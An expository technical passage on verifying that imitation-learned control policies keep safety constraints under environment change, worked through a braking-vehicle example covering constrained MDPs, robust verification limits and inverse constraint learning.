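# Verifying that policies learned from constrained demonstrations keep their constraint in a changing environment

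## Policies, demonstrations, constraints and the ways an environment changes

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Engineers use it when a skill is easier to show than to write down, such as steering a car or grasping an object in a cluttered bin. Each recording, called a demonstration, stores one run of the task as a sequence of observations and the actions the expert chose. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next and is usually a neural network. The observation may be a camera image or a few numbers such as speed and distance, and the action may be a steering angle or a brake command.

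Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer collects demonstrations, picks a form for the policy, and adjusts its parameters until the predicted actions match the expert's as closely as possible across the dataset. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward, trial and error, or model of the physics.

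Experts usually respect limits that nobody records explicitly. A driver keeps a gap to the car ahead, and a surgeon does not pull tissue beyond a certain force. Such a limit is a constraint, a condition that must hold whatever else the task demands, and any event that breaks it is a violation. If the experts never violated the constraint, can anyone verify that a policy trained on their demonstrations will also keep it in an environment where the experts did not work?

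### A vehicle that must stop before a line

One case is small enough to work through by hand. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) must stop before a painted line. At constant deceleration a, a vehicle with speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. On a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², that comes to 6.25 m. On a wet one, with a = 4 m/s², it is 12.5 m. (Both decelerations are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic, and the brakes act at once.)

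The experts drive on the dry road. They start braking 7 m before the line and stop 0.75 m short of it. Behaviour cloning on their runs yields a policy that also brakes at 7 m, and on the dry road it stops in time. On the wet road it brakes at the same point, but by the line its squared speed has dropped only from 100 to 100 − 2·4·7 = 44, so it crosses at about 6.6 m/s and stops 5.5 m beyond the line.

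The policy copied the experts perfectly. If it observes only speed and distance, its inputs at 7 m are the same in the wet as in the dry, so it does exactly what the experts did given those inputs. But the demonstrations fit more than one rule. One is "brake at 7 m". Another is "brake when the distance left equals the stopping distance plus 0.75 m", which is probably closer to what a competent driver has in mind and would start braking at 13.25 m in the wet. No number of extra dry runs at 10 m/s can distinguish these two rules. Dry runs at other speeds would rule out the fixed 7 m, but they would still fit a rule with the dry deceleration built into it.

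Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state in *Learning When to Stop* that if the states an expert passes through in the new environment do not overlap with those in the old one, even infinite data from the old environment cannot determine what the expert would do in the new one. Their example is a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and then has to drive in a blizzard.

### The constraint as a cost

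The usual mathematical frame for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that the earlier history adds nothing to that prediction.) A reward scores how well the task is going. A cost scores how badly a step offends against the constraint, and a cost limit fixes how much of it is tolerable. For runs of fixed length, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the goal in a form equivalent to this:

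maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and κ is the limit. E is the average over the runs that policy π produces. For the vehicle, the state is speed and distance, the action is how hard to brake, and the dynamics are the physics of the tyres on the road. The reward might favour arriving soon. The cost is 1 at the step where the vehicle crosses the line and 0 at every other step. A problem with several constraints has a separate cost and limit for each.

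A limit on average cost still allows some violations. With κ = 0.01, the vehicle may cross the line in one run out of a hundred and still satisfy the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term soft constraint for a limit of this kind, where low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. Setting κ to the lowest possible cost, normally zero, gives a hard constraint, which no run may violate. Much of the literature uses the word "safe" for policies that satisfy only soft constraints, so it is worth checking which kind a result concerns. The cost function can also hide how serious a violation is. The version above assigns the same cost to crossing the line at walking pace as to crossing it at 6.6 m/s.

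The expected cost also depends on the dynamics. With the same policy, cost function and limit, changing only the road raises the expected cost from 0 to 1. A claim that a policy satisfies the constraint is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

### Copying the actions, recovering the constraint, or both

Behaviour cloning copies only the expert's actions. Liu and colleagues note that the resulting policy is particularly hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. The braking policy shows why, since it keeps the rule "brake at 7 m", which was worked out for a dry road, but not the reasoning behind it.

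The alternative is inverse constraint learning, which infers the constraint from the options the experts passed up. In a grid-world example from the same survey, the shortest path to a goal runs straight ahead, but the expert goes around. If the reward is known and favours short paths, the learner infers that the region in the middle is off limits. A constraint learned in this form can still apply when the environment changes. "Do not cross the line" holds on a wet road as well as a dry one, and a planner that has the line and the wet deceleration can work out a new braking point. However, a learner may instead recover the set of states from which braking can no longer prevent a crossing (the backward reachable tube), which depends on the road surface as well as the line.

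Some methods learn both a policy and a constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains a policy to imitate experts and to comply with the constraints shown in their trajectories. The grid-world method also learns both, by alternating between improving a policy and revising its estimate of the constraint until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

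How the result can be verified depends on what the learner took from the demonstrations. If it learned only actions, the verifier needs the constraint from another source, usually an engineer who writes it down. If it estimated the constraint, checking the policy against that estimate is easy, but a policy can pass the check and still break the real constraint.

### Why safe demonstrations do not make a safe policy

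A policy trained to imitate demonstrations can violate a constraint that every demonstration kept. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*. A learned policy is only approximately right, and a series of slightly wrong actions can take a robot into states far from any that the human visited, where the training data offer no guidance and the errors tend to grow. This mismatch between the states the expert reached in training and the states the policy reaches in deployment is called covariate shift.

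Another weakness of behaviour cloning is that its standard training objective, the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's, penalises errors equally in every direction. On the dry road, an imperfect copy that brakes at 8 m and one that brakes at 6 m each depart from the experts for about a tenth of a second, so they receive about the same penalty. The early one stops with 1.75 m to spare, but the late one crosses the line at 2 m/s.

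The margin that the expert leaves also seems to matter a good deal in simulated car racing, a more realistic setting. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, trained policies to drive from a camera image and velocity readings, and counted consecutive laps without a violation. When the expert followed the centre line at 1 m/s, plain imitation managed 50 laps, and so did a variant with an added penalty for heading out of an estimated safe region. When the expert raced near the car's limits, the variant reached 50 laps within 80 rounds of training, while plain imitation never got past 10. Cao and colleagues traced violations to small deviations at critical moments, such as a tight turn at high speed. Plain imitation was already trained with DAgger, in which the expert also labels states that the learner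 itself reached, so covariate shift is unlikely to fully explain the violations. These results come from one simulated track, however, and training was erratic.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) tests more directly whether a policy learned from demonstrations that satisfy a constraint will satisfy it too. Haroon and Fleming took logged runs from 15 simulated control tasks, kept only the runs whose total cost stayed within a budget, cloned those, and ran each clone in the environment its data came from. Twelve of the 15 clones stayed within budget on average. On a navigation task named PointButton2, the clone averaged a cost of 32.9 against a budget of 25, although no run in its training data had exceeded the budget. Filtering still helped considerably, since a clone of the unfiltered data averaged 66.6. But the budget is a soft constraint, which makes this a lenient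 test, and the environment had not changed. Haroon and Fleming also offer a statistical certificate for a less demanding way of filtering, but they state that it covers the training set and not the policy.

A policy can end up in unfamiliar situations through its own errors or because the environment has changed. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats these as separate problems with separate remedies. The separation is useful for verification because imitating the demonstrator more closely can correct the policy's own errors but doesn't address a change in the environment, such as a wet road.

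### What can change

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide a single step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it and ask which has changed. They write about policies that learn from reward, but most of the division applies equally to cloned policies.

Starting states can differ. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark that perturbs simulated robot-arm tasks in seven ways, including changing the arm's initial position. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard trials and 60.77% of trials with altered starting positions. These rates measure task success and don't show how many of the failures violated a constraint. In the vehicle example, a different start might mean arriving at 12 m/s. If the vehicle then brakes 7 m before the line, it crosses at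 5.7 m/s even on a dry road.

The dynamics can differ, so that the same action in the same state leads somewhere else. The wet road is the case to remember.

When sensing changes, the state stays the same but the policy's observation of it changes. If the vehicle's range sensor reads one metre too long, the effect is the same as braking one metre late. In simulation tests by *RoboLab* (2026), robot policies kept success rates of 90–100% under altered lighting, but successful runs often required the wrist camera to be close to its usual pose.

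The task, or the reward that encodes it, can change while the policy stays the same. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot trained to fetch apples whose user now wants any fruit. A new task can send the robot's arm past objects it never had to avoid before, although changing the task does not itself violate the constraint.

An environment can change because other agents start to behave differently. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles moving on a grid. As long as the obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the dynamics stay the same, even though the scene looks different from moment to moment. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, or at random, the dynamics have changed. Similarly, for a policy trained in traffic, ordinary traffic is not a change, but drivers who no longer give way are.

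Finally, the constraint itself can change. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap between cars at a motorway merge, which may be short in slow, dense traffic and good weather but has to be longer at speed in bad weather. Similarly, if the vehicle's rule becomes "stop at least 1 m before the line", the old policy, which stops 0.75 m before it on a dry road, violates the rule on every such run. The vehicle's sensor readings would be the same as before, so the change could not be detected from its data.

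Wibowo and colleagues also include changes to how a policy runs, such as lower numerical precision on a smaller chip. These changes leave the environment the same but can alter the policy's actions, so a check of the original policy may not apply to the compressed copy.

Real changes rarely come one at a time. Rain reduces grip, blurs the camera, slows other drivers and increases the following distance a car should keep. Success under one kind of change is also poor evidence of success under another. In *RoboSeed*, the policy that scored 94.92% under altered lighting scored 65.67% when the camera viewpoint moved. The perturbations are not equally severe, so the difference doesn't reliably show which change is worse, but no one could have predicted the second score from the first. In grid-world experiments with policies trained by reinforcement learning, Wibowo and colleagues found that even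 the ranking of methods depended on which mechanism they altered. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes it covers.

An environment may also change either before a policy is deployed or while it is running. If a vehicle will move from a dry test track to a rainy city, its makers can at least test it in rain beforehand. But rain may also start during a drive, and some changes during use can't be detected until the policy acts. A policy that observes only speed and distance can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one until it brakes, when the vehicle has 7 m left and needs 12.5 m to stop.

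### Proof, testing and monitoring

A proof uses a mathematical model to show that no run within a stated range of conditions violates the constraint. For the braking policy, it could cover every deceleration above about 7.14 m/s² (100/14) and none below. Testing involves running the policy repeatedly and using the number of violations to estimate how often it will violate the constraint under similar conditions, so a thousand stops without a violation on a dry road are evidence about dry roads. Runtime monitoring tracks the policy in use and raises an alarm when a run appears to be heading for a violation. The alarm helps only if there is still room to stop.

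## Stating a claim that can be verified

"The policy keeps the constraint" is not precise enough to prove, test or monitor. For the braking vehicle, a checkable version might be: "On level roads where full braking gives at least 7.5 m/s², at approach speeds up to 10 m/s, the chance that the vehicle crosses the line during a single stop is at most 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence." This version specifies the constraint (not crossing the line), the declared operating conditions (the written set of environments that the claim covers, here the road and the speed), the time horizon (one stop), the permitted violation probability (1 in 1,000) and the confidence (99%).

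The horizon is easy to forget when stating a claim, but it affects the chance of a violation. If stops are independent, a vehicle with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation per stop has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 stops. Much of the theory has no fixed horizon and uses discounting, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy that violates the constraint late can still meet a limit on discounted cost.

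The permitted violation probability limits how often the vehicle may break its constraint in future runs. The confidence describes the evidence for that limit. If someone repeated the data collection and calculation many times, the calculated limit would be correct in at least 99% of the repetitions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by limiting a policy's expected cost and then giving the probability, over the randomness of learning, that the chosen policies meet that limit. A mathematical proof needs no confidence figure, but it depends on its model. Niekum's lecture slides, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, describe formal safety as a self-driving car that provably never crashes "if some model holds".

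### What each form of constraint lets through

| Form | Requirement | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | No run contains an unsafe step | Near misses, however close |
| Bounded expected cost | E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ | A few terrible runs, if the others cost little |
| Bounded probability | P(any unsafe step in a run) ≤ δ | Violations of any length or severity in a fraction δ of runs |
| Temporal logic with a margin | A run satisfies a rule about order and timing with at least m to spare | Anything the rule's author left out |

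*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how much a hard limit on damage can differ from a limit on expected damage. At each step, a program can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run does exactly 5 units of damage. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is also 5, but about a third of its runs exceed 5 and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more.

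Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many requirements in robotics are naturally limits on probability, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle during a run, and that limits on expected cost are not equivalent to them. An inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) connects the two:

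P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

An expected count of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain a violation. A violation rate of 1% does not guarantee a low expected count, because if each of those runs contains 200 unsafe steps, the expected count is 2. An expected count of 1 or more puts no upper limit on the probability of a violation. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the budget of 25 that Haroon and Fleming used for their navigation task allows a violation in every run.

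A hard constraint avoids these problems, but sometimes no policy can meet it. If the wind can blow at any strength, however rarely, no drone is certain to stay clear of a wall. Wachi and colleagues add that stricter constraints usually reduce task performance.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules such as "if a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, stop within three seconds and stay stopped until the crossing is clear". Such a rule is awkward to express as a sum of costs, because whether a step is wrong depends on what happened earlier. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also assigns each run a robustness margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For "always stay before the line", the margin is the smallest distance to the line during the run, counted as negative beyond it. The 7 m policy has a margin of +0.75 m on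 the dry road and −5.5 m on the wet one. Requiring a margin of 0.5 m leaves some room for modelling errors. Averaging the margins can hide a violation, as expected cost does. For example, nine runs at +1 m and one at −5 m average +0.4 m.

When a rule applies to single runs, the claim must also specify how often runs may break it. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm that learns a policy in an unknown environment. With high confidence, the policy's probability of satisfying a temporal-logic rule is close to the best achievable. The guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, so if that policy satisfies the rule in 60% of runs, one that satisfies it in 59% may meet the guarantee.

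### An average that hides a subgroup

Suppose a fleet of the braking vehicles makes 10,000 stops a day, spread equally over 100 crossings. The road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s² at 99 of them, but the last has smooth paving that allows only 4 m/s². Crossing the line has a cost of 1, and the fleet's limit on expected cost is κ = 0.01. The vehicles always stop in time on the ordinary road and never do on the paving, so the expected cost is 0.99·0 + 0.01·1 = 0.01. The fleet meets its limit, but all 100 of the day's violations happen at the same crossing, where no vehicle stops in time for the people using it.

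A limit on probability would not help here, because the probability of a violation per stop is also 0.01. The problem is that the expected-cost constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues averages over starting states, which include the choice of crossing, as well as over chance events during a run. Applying the limit to each crossing separately exposes the problem, since the paved crossing has an expected cost of 1. But someone has to think of grouping stops by crossing, and random testing may not prompt the idea, because a random sample of 100 stops has a 37% chance of including none at the paved crossing.

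### Every environment, or the average one

The same choice arises for environments. Write p(e) for the probability that a policy violates the constraint during a run in environment e. A limit δ can extend to a set of environments in two ways:

for every environment e in the set, p(e) ≤ δ

on average over environments e drawn from the set, E[ p(e) ] ≤ δ

A limit that holds for every environment also holds on average, however often each environment occurs. An average limit can be exceeded in some environments, as the paved crossing shows, but it restricts how common environments with a high violation probability can be. If p(e) averages at most 0.01, then by Markov's inequality at most 2% of environments can have a violation probability of 0.5 or more.

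*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) gives guarantees on the average performance of policies that it optimises on sampled environments, without demonstrations. With 100 sampled environments, one policy had a guaranteed expected success rate of at least 82.2% at 99% confidence, and exhaustive sampling put the true rate at about 91.3%. A policy that failed every time in 17% of environments would satisfy the same guarantee. The average also depends on how often each environment occurs. In an experiment where only the distribution of obstacle sizes changed, the guarantee covered new distributions up to a stated divergence (a measure of difference) from the old one. That limit is also a declared operating condition, but an operator would find it hard to check.

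One compromise is to allow a small share of bad environments and limit the risk of failure in the rest. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) do this in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* for a simulated drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying wind. Each set of weather parameters defines an environment. They learned a policy on 300 sampled environments, without demonstrations, then used flights in 300 others to calculate a lower bound on its probability of success in each. They concluded with 99% confidence that the drone succeeds with probability at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of environments. This comes close to a complete five-part claim, and it separates the risk of failure within an environment (up to 29%) from the risk of encountering a worse environment (up to 2.7%). A cloned policy could be checked the same way, because the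 method doesn't depend on how the policy was learned.

A confidence level can also apply to each environment separately or to all of them together. If each of 300 environments has its own bound at 99% confidence, about three of the bounds may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore required 99.99% confidence in each environment before combining the bounds into one claim at 99%.

The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters in claims about policies. "For every road there is a safe braking point" is weaker than "there is one braking point that is safe on every road". With decelerations between 4 and 8 m/s², a vehicle that can measure the road could start braking as late as 6.25 m before the line on the best surface, but one that cannot must always start at least 12.5 m before it.

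### Robust constrained Markov decision processes

The formal version of "for every environment" is the robust constrained Markov decision process. It replaces the single dynamics of the ordinary constrained problem with an uncertainty set 𝒰. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such a set as all the plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with some historical dataset. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) is an early formulation. With slightly different notation, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, state the problem as:

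minimise max_{P ∈ 𝒰} J₀(π, P) over policies π, subject to max_{P ∈ 𝒰} Jₙ(π, P) ≤ bₙ for every constraint n

Here P is one possible dynamics, J₀ is the expected total cost of doing the task badly, Jₙ is the expected total cost for constraint n, and bₙ is its limit. The policy must meet each limit under the dynamics in 𝒰 that are worst for that constraint. For dynamics, the set 𝒰 serves as the declared operating conditions. Jₙ is still an average over runs, so robustness to the environment does not make a soft constraint hard.

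A verifier already has a policy and only needs to compute its worst case. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2026) explains that this calculation is NP-hard for an arbitrary set 𝒰, which almost certainly rules out an efficient general method. It becomes efficient if 𝒰 is a finite list, or if 𝒰 is rectangular, meaning that the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state and action. Finding a policy is harder than checking one. Even with rectangular sets, deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard, and an erratum to the 2024 paper withdraws its claim to an algorithm that finds near-optimal policies. Someone who has already cloned a policy does not have to solve that problem. But these results concern finite sets of states and actions, and a policy that steers from camera images is a much larger problem to check.

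Rectangular sets also include environments that are almost impossible in practice. For the drone, the adversary could make the wind blow hard from the left in one spot and hard from the right in the next, so the check may reject a policy that would keep its constraint in any real weather. The braking vehicle doesn't have this problem, because its worst case is the lowest grip at every metre, which is a realistic environment.

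### Why training data alone cannot settle the matter

Data from the old environment are not enough to determine what belongs in 𝒰, so someone has to decide. Suppose the braking vehicle will go to one of two towns. The roads allow a deceleration of 8 m/s² in town A and 4 m/s² in town B. Engineers collected all the data on a dry test track before anyone chose a town. A verifier receives the data and the 7 m policy, and either certifies the policy for the new town or refuses. It can use any procedure, including a random one.

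The data have the same distribution whichever town comes next. The verifier's decision depends only on the data, the policy and perhaps some coin flips, so it certifies the policy with the same probability q in both cases. In town A the policy is safe, so the verifier errs by refusing, with probability 1 − q. In town B the policy crosses the line, so the verifier errs by certifying, with probability q. The two error probabilities add up to 1. If the verifier wrongly certifies at most 5% of the time in town B, it also certifies at most 5% of the time in town A, where it should certify every time. A verifier that always refuses never certifies an unsafe policy, but it is useless because it never certifies a safe one either.

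More track data would not change this, and neither would a better network or a closer look at its weights. Nor would it help to let the verifier design its own experiments on the track. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a program that chooses its own experiments in one environment and must then perform in another. If two hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment in the first environment, the program's whole record has the same distribution under both. If no single choice is good under both hypotheses, its final choice must then fall short, on average, under at least one of them. (A similar construction with two systems limits imitation learning even without a change of environment.)

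Prediction problems have the same limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a hypothetical case where all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats but the pictures stay the same, so the pictures alone could not reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that even unlabeled inputs from the new environment are not enough, in general, to determine the error rate there, because the same inputs can fit two different error rates, depending on the kind of shift.

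Town B may be unlikely, but the track data contain no information about how likely it is, so any probability assigned to it is an assumption about the change. The verifier could instead refuse whenever the new situation looks unfamiliar. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies learners that may do this, but it also assumes that some single classifier does well on both the old and the new data. In the two towns, such a verifier would not refuse before the vehicle brakes, because nothing looks unfamiliar until then.

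Every verification therefore depends on a stated assumption about how the environment may change, or on data from deployment. The assumption "full braking never gives less than 7.5 m/s²" excludes town B. Data from a single hard stop in the new town, well away from any line, would distinguish B from A. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that policies within a set built from safe demonstrations remain safe for new tasks. Their proof assumes identical dynamics, so it would cover a new destination on the dry road but not rain.

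### What the braking claim depends on

As noted earlier, the 7 m policy at 10 m/s keeps the constraint exactly when the road allows a deceleration of at least about 7.14 m/s². On a level road, with the tyres at their limit, the deceleration is the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², so at this speed the policy keeps the constraint exactly when the coefficient is at least about 0.73.

If friction varies from stop to stop, the violation probability is the probability that the road has too little of it. Suppose the available deceleration follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². It falls below 7.14 m/s² in about 1.6% of stops. If the mean drops to 7.5 m/s², the figure rises to about 19%, even though the policy is the same.

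The declared conditions should also include speed. If the vehicle always brakes at 7 m, it is safe whenever v²/(2a) ≤ 7, or v² ≤ 14a. That allows 10.6 m/s on the dry road and 7.5 m/s on the wet one, so an operator could keep the policy and make the vehicle approach more slowly in the rain. A minimum deceleration is a better condition than "dry roads only", because a dry road covered in gravel can be slippery too. A driver can also measure deceleration with a brake test before the vehicle goes into service.

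## Recovering a constraint from demonstrations and using it in a new environment

The braking claim could be checked because an engineer had marked its constraint with a painted line. For many tasks, nobody can specify the constraint so explicitly. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that has to avoid terrain that would flip it over. A good driver avoids such terrain without being able to define it. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint from the driver's demonstrations.

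### The learning loop

The learner starts with safe demonstrations, the reward that the experts were pursuing, and an environment or simulator in which it can train policies of its own. Qadri and colleagues analyse a version of the method that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. It begins with the guess that nothing is forbidden and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train the policy that earns the most reward while obeying the current guess: πₙ = argmax J(π, r) over policies π, subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ.
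2. Choose the constraint that penalises the learner's policies most heavily relative to the experts: ĉ = argmax over c of the average of J(πᵢ, c) − J(π_E, c) over all rounds i so far.

J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π over a run, and J(π, c) is its expected total cost. π_E is the expert's policy, ĉ is the current guess, and δ is a small tolerance. With several tasks, the learner trains one policy per task and averages over them in the second step. In practice, the second step amounts to training a classifier that separates the states the learner visited from those the experts visited.

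Suppose the vehicle earns reward for quick progress on the dry road. In the first round the learner has no constraint, so its best policy drives straight over the line at 10 m/s. The experts never do that, so the second step raises the cost of fast crossings. The next policy might brake too late and cross at 3 m/s. The experts never do that either, so the second step raises the cost of slow crossings too. The loop converges when the learner can no longer earn more reward than the experts by behaving in ways they did not.

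### Many constraints fit the same runs

In the first round, the learner also passes through the point 3 m before the line at 10 m/s. No expert was ever there at that speed. A constraint that forbids this state fits the demonstrations just as well as one that forbids crossing the line.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the ambiguity by describing the whole set of cost functions that fit an expert's behaviour. If an action would have earned more reward than what the expert did, it must carry extra cost, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. Other actions the expert avoids get no extra cost.

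That second rule is sensible, but it can make the learned constraint unsafe to reuse in a new task. For example, there might be a ditch behind the vehicle's starting point. Drivers heading for the line have no reason to reverse, so their runs contain no evidence about the ditch, and the learned constraint doesn't forbid entering it. In a new task that involves reversing, the vehicle could then drive into the ditch.

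At the other extreme, a learner could forbid everything that the experts did not do. Yue and colleagues reject this trivial solution because it sacrifices performance. In a new environment, it may also leave no permitted policy.

### What exact learning recovers

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube. This tube contains the failure set, which is the set of states where the constraint is already broken, and also the states from which a violation is inevitable. For a car in a forest, the failure set is where the trees are, and the tube adds every position and speed at which the car can no longer avoid hitting one.

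In the proof, two experts maximize the same reward, but one must avoid the failure set and the other must avoid the whole tube. The first expert must also stay out of the tube, because failure is unavoidable from inside it. The second never enters the failure set, because the tube contains it. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, pick the same best ones, and produce identical demonstrations. No algorithm can tell from those demonstrations which set the expert was required to avoid.

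To show that the loop returns the tube, Qadri and colleagues give the learner and the expert a small bonus for random behaviour. Each then visits every state that its constraint leaves open. In the first round the learner goes everywhere, while the expert goes everywhere except the tube. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit state s, the best possible classifier assigns it the score

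ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

This score is infinite in the states the expert never visits and finite everywhere else. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube, and one round is enough to find them.

The result depends on the experts visiting every safe state. Qadri and colleagues accept that this is hard to guarantee in practice, and note that demonstrations of many different tasks cover more of the space. The formula forbids safe states that no expert visited. For example, the experts on the dry road start braking at 7 m, so they are never closer than that at 10 m/s. Taken literally, the formula would forbid being closer than 7 m at that speed, although 6.25 m is enough. It would also forbid approaching the line at 1 m/s from 5 m away.

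The proof also assumes that failure is certain from any state inside the tube. When a disturbance such as wind acts on the system, the tube contains the states from which the worst disturbance would cause a failure. An expert could pass through some of these states without failing when the disturbance is mild, and the learner would then count them as safe.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle described by its position and heading, which had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's base speed was 0.6. An agile version could add or subtract up to 1.5 from that speed and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while a non-agile version was limited to 0.7 for both. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The non-agile car could reverse at only 0.1, so it could do little to avoid being pushed into the obstacle. The experts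 were policies trained by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the obstacle. The learner received about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, but not the obstacle's location.

Qadri and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true tubes, which they calculated numerically from the dynamics and the obstacle. The tube was larger for the non-agile car, and the constraint learned for each car resembled that car's true tube. The evidence for the match is mainly visual, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that few experts visited. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier research often used agile systems, which may be why learners seemed to recover the failure set itself.

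### The braking example with a learned constraint

In the braking example, the failure set is everything beyond the line. The dry-road tube also includes every position less than v²/16 metres before the line when the vehicle is moving at speed v. At 10 m/s, that distance is 6.25 m. Suppose a learner recovers this tube exactly, and the vehicle then moves to the wet road.

A planner with the learned constraint and the wet deceleration of 4 m/s² can look for the latest safe braking point. If the vehicle starts braking d₀ metres before the line, its squared speed at distance d is 100 − 8(d₀ − d). The learned constraint requires this to be no more than 16d throughout the run. The requirement is strictest where the vehicle stops, and it gives d₀ ≥ 12.5 m, which is exactly the wet stopping distance. The planner found the correct braking point with a constraint learned under different road conditions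 because it used the wet deceleration and the forbidden region still included the line.

The old policy fails on the wet road. It brakes at 7 m, where the vehicle still satisfies the dry-road constraint with 0.75 m to spare, but the vehicle enters the forbidden region 5.5 m before the line and then overshoots, as before. The margin at 7 m does not prevent this, because on the wet road the crossing had been inevitable since 12.5 m. A verifier can therefore use the learned constraint to plan or check whole runs under the wet dynamics, but using it as an alarm threshold on the wet road would give a warning too late.

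In the opposite direction, a constraint learned on the wet road makes a vehicle needlessly cautious on the dry road. It forbids being closer than 12.5 m to the line at 10 m/s, so the vehicle must start slowing at 12.5 m even though 6.25 m would be enough, and it reaches the line about 0.6 s later.

Qadri and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a similar pattern holds in general. A constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious. Moving from a moderately agile system to a less agile one can also make the new policy too cautious, because it has to avoid every state from which it could not keep out of the old tube. This causes no extra caution in the braking example, because a vehicle that can stop before the line on the wet road can also stay out of the dry tube.

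In all these cases, a policy that obeys the learned constraint is safe because the tube contains the failure set. This only helps if a policy can obey the constraint. On the wet road, a vehicle 10 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s satisfies the dry-road constraint, but no action can keep it from breaking the constraint later.

If the learned failure set extends beyond the true failure set, the verifier may reject good policies, but if it omits part of the true set, the verifier may approve a policy that violates the constraint. A check under the new dynamics is sound as long as the learned set covers the whole true set, even if the constraint was learned under other dynamics.

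Qadri and colleagues suggest getting closer to the failure set by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the wet and dry roads, this would return the dry-road tube, because it lies inside the wet-road one. The intersection would come close to the line itself only if some demonstrations came from a vehicle with much better brakes. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. Some other methods learn a barrier function from demonstrations, but this function also depends on the dynamics, because it is used to prove that the system cannot leave the safe region.

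### Reward penalties and hard costs

A simpler method keeps the experts' known reward and, instead of learning a separate constraint, learns a correction to the reward that lowers the value of whatever the experts avoided. A planner can then maximise the corrected reward with ordinary methods. In the bounds that Yue and colleagues compare, learning an explicit cost function takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as learning this correction, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is 100 times as many.

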